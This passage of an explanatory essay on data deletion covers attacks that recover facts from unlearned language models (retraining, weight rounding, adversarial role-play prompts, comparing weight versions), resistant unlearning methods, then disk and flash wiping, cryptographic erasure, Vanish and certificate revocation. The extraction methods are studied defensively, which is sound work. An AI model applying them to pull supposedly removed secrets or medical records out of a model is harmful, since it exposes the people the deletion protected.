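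The experiments mainly used Llama 3 8B and three sets of facts from its pre-training: dates of twentieth-century events, exam questions, and questions about dangerous topics such as bioweapons. The unlearning methods were gradient ascent with a retain term, RMU, and training on wrong answers. In every case, retraining on some of the facts brought accuracy on the facts left out of the retraining back to at least 88% of what the original model reached after the same retraining. Stronger unlearning barely reduced this recovery, even when it damaged the model.

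A fourth set of facts, randomly generated names and birth years that the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning, gave a different result. The first version of this dataset contained duplicate names with conflicting birth years, and the unlearned facts came back. After a reviewer's question, the researchers corrected the dataset, and most of the facts no longer came back. RMU still failed to remove them, but for the other two methods the recovery rate was below 35%. This rate is a fraction of the original model's accuracy, so accuracy was also below 35%. A model that had never been taught the birth years reached 31.2% after the same retraining, so the two methods had left little or nothing for this attack to recover.

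The attack can find hidden birthdays. In a separate test, Deeb and Roger taught the model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and unlearned the birthdays by training only the second half, so the information was certainly still there. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, but retraining on some of them quickly raised accuracy on the others to 83%. This makes the negative result on the corrected dataset more credible.

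Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, so unlearning can reverse the change more completely. If so, tests on freshly taught facts overstate how well unlearning would work on a secret learned in pre-training. However, Hu and colleagues also used freshly taught facts and recovered them from models that had gone through the same kind of gradient ascent. The two studies used different models and settings, but they also used different attacks, and Deeb and Roger never tried reading the least likely answers. They acknowledge that their test can miss information, for instance if a method hides each fact in a different part of the model.

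Later tests recovered unlearned facts with less data, or with data less likely to raise suspicion. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), fine-tuning a small Llama model on a tenth of the forget set raised accuracy on the other facts from 0% to more than 60% in the worst case. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), Yoon, Hong and colleagues had a model unlearn ten invented authors, then fine-tuned it on questions about other people, using none of the forgotten facts. Fine-tuning on questions of the form "What is the full name of the author born in Taipei on this date?" brought back the forgotten authors' names. When the model had unlearned through gradient ascent, fine-tuning on differently worded questions about the forgotten authors themselves did not bring the names back.

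Yoon and colleagues traced this to the wording of the forget set, where every answer began with the same stock phrase. Unlearning had lowered the probability of that phrase more than the probability of the names. Once harmless examples restored the phrase, the model produced the names again. A company that fine-tunes a provider's model on its own configuration files could conceivably restore a forgotten key by accident in a similar way. A service that screened customers' data for the forgotten names would miss this because the names aren't in the data.

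Based on this finding, the researchers paraphrased the forget set so that its questions no longer shared a form, then repeated the unlearning. After 50 steps of unlearning, the fine-tuning that had worked before recovered none of the names. The model also kept more of its other knowledge, though it still lost much of what it knew about the authors it was meant to retain.

### Rounding the weights

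People often shrink a model by storing each weight with fewer digits, which is called quantisation. Zhang and colleagues found that this can undo unlearning by accident. They tested methods that included a retain term, using news articles and the Harry Potter books. On average, the unlearned models kept 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, and this rose to 83% after rounding to 4 bits per weight.

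The explanation lies in how little unlearning changes each weight. A simple form of quantisation with N bits rounds a weight $w$ to the nearest multiple of a step Δ:

$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \text{Round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

If the largest weight in a group is 0.8, rounding to 4 bits gives steps of 0.1. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.32 to 0.34, both values round to 0.3, so the rounded weight is the same as it would be without unlearning. With 8 bits, the steps are 0.00625, and the two values round to different numbers.

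The effect varied by method in a newer test. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports four measures of remaining knowledge for several unlearning methods, before and after 4-bit rounding. One measure rose from 0 to 71 for a simplified version of NPO, while all four fell for RMU. All four stayed at 0 for gradient ascent without a retain term, but that method can wreck a model, so there may have been nothing left to restore.

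The effect was weak on private data. When Hu and colleagues rounded their unlearned models to 4 bits, ordinary answers about birth years and insurance numbers were almost as wrong as before. Rounding could even destroy much of the trace that the reversed reading relied on. For one model unlearned with gradient ascent, reading the least likely digits cut the error on insurance numbers from 100% to 11%, but after 4-bit rounding the same method gave an error of 80%.

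Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that private data behaves differently from general knowledge, but their training settings could be responsible instead. They used learning rates of 0.0002 to 0.001 for unlearning, while the benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues describe use 0.00001 or less. The rates aren't strictly comparable, because Hu and colleagues trained a compact add-on rather than all the weights directly. But larger steps should move more weights past a rounding boundary, and Zhang and colleagues propose higher learning rates as a defence for that reason. The weak result therefore doesn't show that a rounded model is safe to publish.

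### Asking the right question

The attacks described so far require access to the model's internals or the ability to train it. Gupta and colleagues tested what someone can do with prompts alone. They used four methods, including NPO and RMU, to make Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct unlearn facts about two invented authors. A second model then wrote prompts to extract those facts, for example by claiming academic authority or asking the model to play a role, and rewrote the prompts that failed. Between 72.8% and 84.3% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the unlearning method, compared with 87.5% against the model before unlearning. Translating the questions into seven other languages exposed far less, with 2.95% of answers leaking, although this was measured differently.

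The high success rates probably overstate the leak. An automated judge scored each answer from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.2 counted as a success. When a person checked ten answers, the judge was right about seven, and two of its three mistakes were plausible but false answers counted as leaks. Some of the facts were also easy to guess. In Gupta and colleagues' printed example, an unlearned model correctly gives Kuwait City as the birthplace of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. A model never trained on his biography might well give the same answer because of his surname. The experiment needed a comparison with a model retrained without the data and attacked in the same way, as Hu and colleagues had.

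### Keeping the old version

Wu and colleagues attacked retrained models by comparing the old model with the new one, but they needed the beginning of each deleted text. *TRACE* (2026) describes an attack on approximate unlearning that needs only the model's weights from before and after unlearning.

The program starts with the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for every token in the model's vocabulary. Unlearning changes the entries for the tokens it processes, so comparing the old table with the new one yields a short list of tokens that the deleted text probably contained. The program then builds sequences from these tokens step by step, keeping those to which the old model assigns a high probability and the new model a low one. It first explores many possible openings, then completes the best ones.

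With Llama 2 7B and a set of questions and answers about invented authors, this reproduced 90% to 96% of the unlearned texts word for word across six unlearning methods, including NPO. With the much smaller TinyLlama, it reproduced 68% to 79%. The researchers had fine-tuned the models on these texts beforehand, so a document that appeared once in pre-training would probably be harder to reconstruct.

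Providers often keep old versions of a model so they can audit or reverse changes, and unlearning makes these archives more sensitive.

### Methods built to resist

Several groups have tried to design unlearning that survives retraining. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, began by asking why it is usually so easy to reverse. A model's internal representation of a text is a point in a space with thousands of directions. For the texts in a forget set, most of the variation lies along a few directions that the texts share. Xiao and colleagues found that ordinary unlearning moves the points mainly along these shared directions, and that retraining on related facts often undoes more than 90% of the movement. According to their approximate theory, the share that an attacker recovers along direction $k$ after $T$ steps of training is

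$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variation along that direction and $c$ is a constant. If one direction has a hundredth of the variation of another, the attacker needs a hundred times as many steps to undo the same share of the change.

Their method therefore removes the shared directions before computing the unlearning loss, so the changes fall on the remaining ones. They combined it with an existing technique that filters each training step in a similar way. The table shows accuracy on forgotten facts that the attacker did not retrain on. The ordinary method turns the output of certain layers away from its original direction.

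| Forgotten facts | Original model | Ordinary method, before and after the attack | Resistant combination, before and after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 57.6% | 27.3%, then 55.8% | 25.9%, then 31.6% |
| Biology | 64.0% | 29.9%, then 58.8% | 22.8%, then 26.4% |
| Dates of events | 68.4% | 27.0%, then 51.5% | 25.9%, then 30.9% |

Guessing among four answers would give 25%, so the resistant models ended up only slightly above chance. They also lost very little general knowledge. Much of the improvement came from the older filtering technique, which on its own limited accuracy after the attack to between 30% and 39%. The models had learned all these facts in pre-training, where Deeb and Roger had found every method inadequate. These results are the best evidence so far that unlearning that takes little compute can remove information rather than only hide it.

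This is evidence about only one kind of attack, since Xiao and colleagues did not test rounding or adversarial prompts. Earlier defences against retraining have also failed under more thorough attacks. Deeb and Roger recovered the information from a model protected by one such defence, RepNoise, by trying more learning rates and training times.

### A key and a diagnosis

The database key in the developer's script is a good candidate for removal in one respect, because a provider can clearly define successful removal. Nobody can infer a random string from other data, so the model should treat the true key like any other string of the same form. A tester can check this by comparing the key with decoys. Any consistent difference, in either direction, means that a trace of the key remains.

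Recovering most of a key may be as useful to a thief as recovering all of it, because the thief can test guesses. If an attack gets one character wrong in a 32-character key made of letters and digits, and the thief doesn't know which one, there are only 32 × 61, or 1,952, alternatives to try.

The customer's diagnosis is harder to remove cleanly because a model may also infer it from other documents. A correct answer after unlearning therefore doesn't prove that the method failed, and continuing to unlearn until the model can no longer infer the diagnosis would damage its knowledge of medicine. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that models store different people, brands and concepts in overlapping representations, so even a narrow request to remove one can damage the model's knowledge of another that seems unrelated. Testing only the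 requested item would not reveal this damage.

### Who could recover what

How much hiding is worth depends on what an attacker can reach.

| Way of recovering the information | What the attacker needs | Possible through an ordinary chat interface? |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off a filter | Control of the software around the model | No |
| Adversarial prompts | Permission to ask questions, and many attempts | Yes |
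| Reading the least likely answers | The probability of every valid character, and the format of the secret | No |
| Further training | The weights, or a service that fine-tunes the model | Only if the provider offers fine-tuning |
| Rounding | The weights | Only if the provider itself serves a rounded version |
| Comparing two versions | Both sets of weights | No |

Suppression is useful when people can reach a model only through a chat interface. If the provider returns text without probabilities and offers no fine-tuning, outsiders can only try prompts, and a filter on the output can catch an exact copy of a known key. Deeb and Roger accept that making information hard enough to reach may sometimes be sufficient, but warn that testers tend to overestimate how well a model resists clever prompts. If the provider later offers fine-tuning, or an intruder copies the weights, the hidden answer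 becomes recoverable, and the person it concerns has no way to find out that this has happened.

Once a developer has published the weights, anyone can try every attack in the table except those that need an unpublished earlier version. They can do so in private, as often as they like, and can also use attacks not yet invented. For example, the reversed reading is a very simple trick that appeared years after gradient ascent came into use, and it works on any copy that somebody has kept. NPO and the newer resistant methods have so far held up better, but a developer who relies on them can't withdraw a published model when a better attack appears. A developer who finds a medical record in the training data before release therefore has reason to retrain without it or not to publish the weights.

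## What does the history of wiping disks and files show?

People who sold or threw away computers had to erase their data from the disks long before anyone tried to remove information from a language model. They too found that data could seem to be gone and still be recoverable. Researchers tested the erasure methods by trying to recover the data, which is also how they now test unlearning.

Suppose the developer also deletes the script from the company laptop. A disk stores data in numbered blocks, and the file system keeps an index of which blocks belong to which file. Deleting a file usually removes its index entry and marks its blocks as free. The blocks still contain the script, with the database key and the medical record, until the computer writes something else there. As Garfinkel and Malan (2006) write in *One Big File Is Not Enough*, the usual delete commands "don't actually delete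 information". Recovery programs ignore the index and read the blocks directly.

### Traces under an overwrite

Gutmann (1996), in *Secure Deletion of Data from Magnetic and Solid-State Memory*, argued that overwriting the old blocks might not be enough to erase the data on the magnetic disks of the time. Such a disk stores each bit in the magnetisation of a tiny area, and the write head changes most but not all of the material in that area. In Gutmann's simplified example, writing a 1 over an old 1 leaves a signal of 1.05, and writing a 1 over an old 0 leaves 0.95. The drive reads both as 1. Somebody with a good oscilloscope could record the raw signal, subtract the signal of a perfect 1, and identify the old bit by whether the remaining 0.05 is positive or negative.

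The head also doesn't return to exactly the same position each time, so a strip of old data can survive along the edge of a track. A magnetic force microscope, which moves a fine magnetic tip across the surface, can image these strips. Gutmann estimated that one image took 2 to 10 minutes once the operator had found the right place, and that an enthusiast could build a suitable instrument for about $1,400. Crawford (2021) describes some earlier experimental support from a 1987 master's thesis, whose author connected a spectrum analyser to a read head and reconstructed the contents of an erased disk with some confidence.

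Gutmann's defence was to overwrite the disk many times with patterns that flip the magnetic material back and forth as deeply as possible. The suitable patterns depend on how the drive encodes its data. For one common family of encodings, a repeating four-bit pattern would work, but the right one varied between drives, so he listed all 16. With patterns for other encodings and some random data, the full list came to 35 passes.

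Many people then applied all 35 passes to every drive. In a later *Epilogue* to the paper, Gutmann complained that they treated the list as "a kind of voodoo incantation to banish evil spirits". No drive uses all the encodings on the list, so none needs all the passes. For modern drives, he recommended a few passes of random data. The misunderstanding lasted for years, and in July 2005 kleiman was still sharing the epilogue with a security mailing list at Gutmann's request, in *Peter Gutmann data deletion theaory?*.

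Even the few passes were probably more than anyone needed. Gutmann's paper gives good evidence that overwriting leaves physical traces, but much less that somebody could reassemble whole files from them. NBER's *Can Intelligence Agencies Read Overwritten Data?* calls it an extraordinary claim that spy agencies do this, and describes checking Gutmann's references at a Harvard library. Gutmann noted in 1996 that the oscilloscope method no longer worked on drives with newer encodings. According to Crawford, NIST was already advising a single overwrite in 2006.

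### What 158 second-hand drives contained

During the argument about microscopes, people were selling drives they hadn't wiped at all. Simson Garfinkel came across the problem in August 1998, when he bought ten used computers for a project. As he recounts in *Remembrance of Data Passed* (2004), the first had been a law firm's file server and still held its clients' documents. The next few held files including a database of mental health patients and a novelist's draft.

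Garfinkel and Abhi Shelat, then graduate students at MIT, measured how common this was by buying 158 used drives from eBay and other sellers, for less than $1,000 in total, and searching them. MIT News reported in 2003 that the previous owners had properly wiped only 12. The others contained more than 5,000 credit card numbers, along with medical records, company accounts and gigabytes of personal email. Ferrell puts the properly wiped share at 9%, presumably counting only the drives that still worked, since 12 out of 158 is less than 8%. About 17% still had an intact operating system, so a buyer could have started a computer from them.

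The sample came from people who sell old drives, so it would not include organisations that shred theirs. Garfinkel (2006) says that he and Shelat did not determine why the data had been left behind. The owners may have forgotten to wipe the drives, or they may have deleted the files and thought that this was enough. In either case, one ordinary overwrite would have protected nearly everything the students found. The 35-pass procedure addressed an attack that nobody had publicly carried out on a large scale, while most of the drives on sale had not been effectively overwritten even once.

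### Copies the computer can't reach

Flash memory, which has replaced magnetic disks in most laptops, made even overwriting unreliable. Flash chips store data in pages, with 64 to 256 pages to a block. A drive can write to a single page but can erase only a whole block. So when the developer edits the script, the drive writes the new version to a fresh page and updates an internal map so that the computer finds it at the old address. The old page remains on the chip until the drive erases its block, but the computer no longer has an address for it.

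In *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives* (2011), Wei, Grupp and colleagues measured how much data remains on these drives after attempts to erase it. They filled drives with recognisable 88-byte patterns, tried to erase them, then took the drives apart and read the chips directly. Their chip reader cost $1,000 to build, and they thought a simpler one would cost as little as $200. In a first test, they saved 1,000 small files to one drive and found up to 16 old copies of some files.

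They then tested 13 published methods for destroying a single file, most of which overwrite it several times and then delete it. Every method failed, leaving between 4% and 75% of the file on ordinary flash drives in its worst run, and up to 85% on a USB stick. Gutmann's 35 passes left up to 4.3% on the flash drives and 72% on the USB stick. The test files were a gigabyte each, so even 4% is about 40 megabytes, while a database key takes up a few dozen bytes. Overwriting a flash drive's free space 100 times still left 79% to 87% of the deleted files.

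Wiping a whole drive worked better but sometimes failed. Overwriting everything twice was usually enough, but one drive still held about a gigabyte of old data after 20 passes. Strong magnets, which ruin a magnetic disk, had no effect on the data in any of the seven flash chips tested. The best option was the drive's own erase command, because the manufacturer's software can reach the hidden pages. Eight of the 12 drives supported one. One of the eight encrypted its data, so the researchers couldn't check the result. Four of the other seven erased everything reliably. Two worked only if their internal software had recently restarted, and reported an error otherwise. The last reported success but left all the data in place, and a computer could still open the file system.

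The drives tested are old, so their failure rates are weak evidence about drives sold today. But the hidden copies result from how flash works, and current drives still have them. Wei and colleagues also showed that manufacturers could fix the problem of erasing single files. A drive can't erase just one page, but it can overwrite the data there by turning all the remaining 1s into 0s. This caused no errors in neighbouring data on some chips, but on others errors appeared after only a few such changes. In a simulation of chips that tolerated 16 changes per block, cleaning pages this way immediately made writing 6.4 times slower on average.

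The same study also contains a good deal of reassuring evidence. Four drives did what their manufacturers promised. The researchers, who had worked closely with several government agencies, knew of no public demonstration of bulk data recovery from overwritten magnetic disks, though they allowed that there might have been secret ones. Owners of modern drives can expect their data to be gone if they use the method meant for their drive, apply it to the whole drive, and check the result.

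### Erasing by destroying a key

A backup tape stored off site can't be overwritten unless somebody fetches it. *A Revocable Backup System* (Boneh and Lipton, 1996), presented at the same conference as Gutmann's overwriting patterns, describes a system that avoids this problem by encrypting each file with its own random key before copying it to tape. When the user wants the file gone, the system deletes the key, which makes the copy on every tape unreadable. This method, called cryptographic erasure, works even on tapes that nobody has mounted for years. One use Boneh and Lipton suggested was letting patients remove their medical files from a hospital's system when they leave.

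The difficulty is that the keys need backing up too, or a disk crash would destroy every file. If the system copied its list of keys to tape as it stood, the deleted key would survive there. Boneh and Lipton therefore encrypt the list with a master key that changes at every backup. The tape from day $t$ contains

$$E_{k}(F), \quad E_{m_t}(K_t)$$

where $E$ stands for encryption, $F$ is the file, $k$ its key, $K_t$ the list of keys on that day and $m_t$ that day's master key. If the user deletes $k$, the next day's list no longer contains it. The system also replaces $m_t$ with $m_{t+1}$ and forgets the old one. Nobody can then open the old list, recover $k$ and read $F$. With daily backups, the file becomes unreadable within 24 hours of the request.

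The master key never goes onto the tape in readable form. In the simplest version, an operator writes it on paper after each backup and destroys the previous note. An operator who keeps yesterday's note can still recover the file.

Tim May raised this kind of weakness within months. In an October 1996 discussion headed *"Forward Privacy" for ISPs and Customers*, he objected that keys are data too, so the method only moves the problem, and he expected many internet providers to keep backups of the disk with the keys. He was right that the keys still need deleting. But a key is a few dozen bytes long, and destroying it in one or two known places is much easier than finding every tape. The method therefore gives an organisation a chance of solving the problem, provided it planned for this before making the first backup.

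A more serious limit is that the key controls only the copies encrypted with it. Boneh and Lipton acknowledge that if a user moves or copies a file in their system, the new copy is unprotected. A printout or an emailed copy is also unprotected.

In *File System Design with Assured Delete*, Perlman explains that keeping many backups in different places protects an organisation's data from disasters but makes the data hard to delete. Her design hands part of the key management to an outside service, the "ephemerizer", which destroys keys on schedule. A file can have an expiry date from the start, or its owner can have it deleted on demand. The organisation needs to place only limited trust in the service, but must rely on it to destroy the keys.

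### How Vanish tried to make data expire

In 2009, Roxana Geambasu, Tadayoshi Kohno and colleagues at the University of Washington presented Vanish, a system meant to work without a trusted keyholder. They designed it to make emails and posts unreadable after some hours, including copies the sender could not reach. Vanish encrypted the message with a random key, split the key into shares, and scattered the shares across Vuze, a file-sharing network of about a million computers. It then deleted its own copy of the key. Computers on the network dropped stored entries after about eight hours. A recipient who opened the message in time could collect enough shares to rebuild the key, but after that too few would remain.

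In 2010, Scott Wolchok, Owen Hofmann and colleagues defeated Vanish by joining the Vuze network under many false identities. Computers on Vuze routinely copied their entries to neighbours, so the false members received many of the key shares and saved them before they expired. The attackers could recover the keys to more than 99% of Vanish messages, at around a hundredth of the cost the designers had estimated.

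Splitting the key was meant to make this difficult, but it helps only while the attacker holds a small part of the network. Suppose any 7 of 10 shares are enough to rebuild a key, so that honest recipients can cope with a few missing shares. The attacker can then cope with missing shares too. An attacker who records a random half of all shares can rebuild about 17% of the keys, and one who records 90% can rebuild about 99%.

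Vanish relied on a million strangers' computers to delete data, and nobody could check whether they had. The sellers who logged prompts on an AI marketplace exploited similar trust. Even if Vanish had worked perfectly, a recipient could have saved the message while it was readable.

### The present standard

On 26 September 2025, NIST published the second revision of its guidelines, SP 800-88, replacing the version of 2014. It sorts the methods by how much effort they can withstand:

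- **Clear** replaces the data in every place that the user can address, through the drive's ordinary interface. It protects against simple recovery tools.
- **Purge** makes recovery infeasible even for a state-of-the-art laboratory, but leaves the device potentially usable. The drive's own erase commands and cryptographic erasure belong here.
- **Destroy** gives the same protection and also makes the device unusable, for example by burning or melting it.

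The NIST draft standard of July 2025 reflects most of this history. It states that repeated overwriting, sometimes with as many as 39 passes, adds very little protection and should be avoided. It also warns that applying habits from magnetic disks to flash drives can expose data, because an ordinary overwrite misses the drives' spare areas. Shredding has become less reliable too, because a small fragment of a modern device can hold a lot of data, and the draft reserves it for the least sensitive information. NIST explained on releasing the final version that it leaves the details for each type of device to other standards.

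The draft accepts cryptographic erasure only if the owner encrypted all the data before storing it, knows where the keys are, and can erase every copy of them. It doesn't accept the method if somebody switched on encryption after saving sensitive files, because earlier unencrypted versions may remain. It also advises against relying on the method if the keys are in a backup or held by another party, unless there is good evidence of how that party handles them. This rule reflects Tim May's objection. According to BitRaser, which sells erasure software, the final version requires encryption with a strength of at least 128 bits. Trying every key of that length at a billion billion guesses per second would take about 11 trillion years.

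For cloud storage, the draft says cryptographic erasure may be the only workable option, since customers can't get at the disks. It advises customers to find out how deletion works before storing anything sensitive.

NIST also distinguishes verification, which checks whether the erasing tool finished without errors, from validation, which checks whether what the tool did was right for the data. A shredder may run perfectly but produce pieces that are 50% too large, and an overwrite may finish without an error but miss the spare areas of a flash drive. In both cases, whoever is responsible should reject the result and use another method. The organisation should then complete a certificate with the serial number, the method, the tool and the name of the person who checked the result.

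These checks rely heavily on what the equipment reports. Under the draft, nobody has to sample the drive's contents afterwards unless the organisation requires it. The drive that reported success while keeping everything would therefore pass verification, and only doubts about its manufacturer would stop it at the next stage. The draft does tell buyers to ask for the manufacturer's test results. Swanson and Wei (2010) had proposed a procedure called SAFE that allows a stronger check. It destroys the key and then erases every block, so that someone can take the drive apart and confirm that the blocks are empty. This check is impossible if only the key is destroyed.

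### Disks, contexts and weights

The table compares wiping a drive with the two kinds of deletion in AI systems, assuming that whoever does the deleting is competent and honest.

| | Wiping a drive | Purging a context | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does anyone know where the data is? | Yes for a whole drive, often not for one file on a flash drive | Yes in the conversation and saved notes, often not after other companies have handled the prompt | No, because it is spread across weights that also serve other purposes |
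| Can anyone list every copy? | Only an owner who has kept track of drives and backups | Rarely | The developer can list its own versions of the model, but not those that others downloaded |
| Can anyone check success? | Yes, by reading the chips, though few owners do | Yes on systems that the operator controls; elsewhere a test can reveal only failures | Attacks can reveal failure; proof requires retraining with a trustworthy log |
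| What typically survives? | Nothing on the drive after a correct wipe, but often backups and forgotten devices | Transcripts, logs, summaries and copies at other companies | Traces in the weights after cheap methods, and older versions of the model |

Clearing a conversation is much like deleting a file. The first changes what the model will read next and the second changes what the index lists, but in both cases the content remains somewhere else. To work efficiently, flash drives and servers that cache prompts both make copies that users neither see nor control. Crawford also mentions the drives inside office copiers, which few people think of as computers. Most users of an AI assistant similarly overlook the router between them and the model.

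Cryptographic erasure could work well here. A provider could encrypt each user's conversations with a separate key from the moment it receives them, and destroy that key when the user asks for deletion. Every encrypted backup would immediately become unreadable, months before the provider overwrote it. NIST's conditions would still apply. No backup of the key can survive, and destroying the key doesn't affect readable copies that the provider has already passed to a human reviewer, another company or a training dataset. A court that ordered a provider to preserve conversations would presumably order it to preserve the keys too.

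Destroying a key can't erase only what a model has learned from the developer's script, because that information has no key of its own. A company can encrypt the weights file and destroy its key, but this erases the whole model, because the same numbers hold what the model learned from everything else. The nearest equivalent is to train a separate add-on on the sensitive data. The company can then encrypt the add-on with its own key or delete it. Like encrypting a backup, this works only if somebody decided on it before training on the data.

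Gutmann's magnetic traces have a parallel in unlearning. A 1 written over a 0 gave a slightly low reading, revealing the earlier 0. Similarly, when gradient ascent pushes a digit to the bottom of a model's ranking, the low rank reveals the original digit. But nobody has publicly shown bulk recovery from an overwritten disk, whereas researchers have repeatedly recovered facts from unlearned models with ordinary computers. Denser disks and newer encodings also made old magnetic traces harder to read, while larger models tend to memorise more. Fears about overwritten disks turned out to be exaggerated, but this is no reason to expect the same of unlearning.

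## Why do leaked credentials keep working for years?

Once an administrator changes the database key in the developer's script, every copy of the old key is useless, including those in logs and models. This makes credentials much easier to deal with than other sensitive information, provided that somebody makes the change and it reaches every system that checks the credential. Website certificates have had trouble with the second condition, because revocations have to reach billions of browsers. For API keys, which programs use to identify themselves to a service, the first condition is the harder one to meet. The service that issued the key usually also checks it, so it could refuse a leaked key within seconds, but often nobody revokes the key.

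### Getting the news to browsers

When a browser connects to a bank's website, the server presents a certificate, a file in which a certificate authority such as Let's Encrypt or DigiCert vouches that a public key belongs to the bank's domain name. The server proves that it owns the certificate by using the matching private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone who steals the private key can pose as the bank to visitors whose traffic they can intercept, for instance by running the wifi in a café.

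The authority's signature on the certificate stays valid until the certificate expires. The authority can't alter copies already in circulation, so it has to announce separately that they shouldn't be trusted. The oldest way to do this is a certificate revocation list, a signed file with the serial numbers of all revoked certificates that have not yet expired. *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026), an article from APNIC, the registry that allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, shows part of a list from Let's Encrypt. That list, dated 22 April 2026, had 1,562 entries, and the next one was due nine days later, so a browser that relied on it could accept a newly revoked certificate for up to nine days. Fetching the lists was also slow, because a browser needed one from every authority whose certificates it encountered, just to look up a single serial number in each. Browsers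 therefore generally didn't fetch them.

In 1999, engineers standardised a quicker check, the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). The browser sends the authority one certificate's serial number and gets back a signed answer: good, revoked or unknown. Browsers were slow to adopt it, as Ristić (2025) recounts in *The Slow Death of OCSP*. Internet Explorer turned it on by default in 2006, Firefox and Chrome had it in 2008, and Apple followed in 2011. Authorities had received few requests until then and had spent little on their servers, which often failed when the requests came.

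Browser makers then had to decide what to do when no answer arrived. If the browser refused to connect, a fault at one authority would cut people off from thousands of working websites. It would also break the login pages of hotel wifi, which block the rest of the internet until the guest signs in. Most browsers therefore treated the certificate as good, a policy engineers call soft-fail.

Soft-fail gives little protection against the people revocation is meant to stop. A thief with the bank's private key can't use it until visitors' traffic passes through a computer the thief controls. The thief can then usually see the OCSP request too, because browsers send it unencrypted, and block it. The browser times out and accepts the revoked certificate. Chrome disabled OCSP in 2012, and Ristić thinks this made it a better browser.

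OCSP had other weaknesses. Authorities prepared their answers in advance, and Ristić found that answers from several popular authorities stayed valid for about seven days. A thief could save a "good" answer from just before the revocation and present it until it expired. The requests also showed the authority which websites people at a given internet address were visiting.

A later design, stapling, lets the website fetch the signed answer itself and send it with the certificate. This solves the privacy problem and saves the browser a request, but a thief running a fake site can leave the answer out. To prevent this, engineers in 2015 added an optional marker to certificates that tells browsers to reject the certificate unless a fresh answer comes with it. Firefox supported the marker, but Chrome and Safari never did. Ristić suspects one reason was poor support for stapling in the most popular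 web server software.

### After Heartbleed

In April 2014, researchers announced Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the encryption software that a large share of websites used. An attacker could read pieces of a server's memory, possibly including its private key, without leaving a trace. Owners couldn't tell whether anyone had taken their key, so the safe course was to assume someone had. They needed to install the fixed version, get a new certificate with a new key, and revoke the old certificate.

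Within three weeks, about 93% of the sites affected by Heartbleed had corrected their software, but most had not replaced or revoked their certificates. Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues followed the certificates of the million most popular domains over six months in *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*. They found that after three weeks, more than 73% of the vulnerable certificates had not been replaced and more than 87% had not been revoked.

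Even among owners who got a new certificate, 60% didn't revoke the old one, and a fifth of those old certificates would have stayed valid for at least two more years. Getting a new certificate doesn't stop a thief from using the old one on a fake site. Dumitraș (2014), one of the researchers, believes many administrators did not understand this. He also concluded that the system depends on manual work by owners and is ill prepared for mass revocations. Revocations fell drastically at weekends, even immediately after the announcement, which supports his conclusion.

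Visitors' browsers might not have detected a revocation anyway. Netcraft's *Certificate revocation* found that only 24% of certificates in its survey at the time were on websites that stapled an OCSP response.

### Letting certificates run out

Adam Langley of Google had suggested a way around the problem some years earlier, in a post that APNIC's article quotes. If certificates lasted only a few days, browsers could stop checking for revocation, and an owner could cancel a certificate by not renewing it. A browser checks expiry by comparing the date in the certificate with its own clock, so a thief can't prevent the check by blocking the visitor's other traffic.

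The industry has been moving in this direction since 2023, when the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, made OCSP optional. In August 2025, Let's Encrypt turned off its OCSP service, which had handled about 340 billion requests a month at its peak earlier that year. Aas gives privacy as the main reason in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*. Let's Encrypt deliberately kept no record of who was visiting which site, but it could have kept one by accident, or a government could have forced it to. The service also took considerable resources to run. Let's Encrypt now publishes only revocation lists.

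Ristić recommended that sites wanting better security use the six-day certificates that Let's Encrypt was then about to introduce. Even with OCSP at its best, a thief could misuse a revoked certificate for up to a week, because OCSP answers were valid for seven days. A six-day certificate expires sooner than that, even if nobody notices the theft.

Ordinary certificates will still last longer than short-lived ones, but their lifetimes will be much shorter than before. In April 2025, the CA/Browser Forum adopted a schedule proposed by Clint Wilson of Apple (*Ballot SC081v3*, 2025). All four browser makers that voted supported it, as did 25 certificate authorities, with five abstentions and no votes against. The dates below come from the security researcher Scott Helme. The last column assumes that a thief copies the private key at a random moment in the certificate's life, which leaves half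 of that life on average.

| Certificate issued | Maximum lifetime | Average time left after a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 199 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 50 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 23.5 days |

The benefit also depends on the site generating a new private key at each renewal. Certificates are public, so if the site keeps its old key, anyone who has stolen it can download the new certificate and keep impersonating the site.

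The ballot gives several reasons besides theft for shortening certificate lifetimes. A certificate records what was true on the day it was issued, and domains can change hands afterward. Authorities sometimes issue certificates wrongly, and a shorter lifetime limits the damage. Frequent renewal also pushes owners to automate the process, which helps when everyone has to replace a weak encryption method quickly. The ballot calls relying on revocation alone untenable, because the checks slow down page loading and several parties have to act before a revocation has any effect, but it describes validity periods and their enforcement as "incredibly reliable".

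### Doubts about 47 days

The authorities that abstained mostly supported shorter certificate lifetimes but doubted the final cut to 47 days. SECOM, a Japanese company, said it could not explain to customers why certificates should last 47 days instead of 90. TWCA, from Taiwan, called the drop from 100 days to 47 too drastic and said nobody could show users how risky 100 days would be. It also feared that some site owners who failed to automate renewal would give up encryption, since browsers show a full-page warning for an expired certificate but only a small one for an unencrypted site. IdenTrust accepted shorter lifetimes for basic certificates, which authorities can issue using automated checks, but saw no proven benefit for those that also confirm an organisation's identity. Japan Registry Services was unsure whether the timetable was realistic.

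HARICA, a Greek certificate authority, voted yes but had raised the most detailed objections in the debate, which Wilson (2025) opened with *Discussion Period Begins*. It estimated that authorities would eventually have to issue eight times as many certificates, which might overload the public logs that record them. It compared certificates to passports, which states don't replace every year just because a few people change their names. It also argued that an attacker in the right position on the network could exploit even a certificate that lasted five days.

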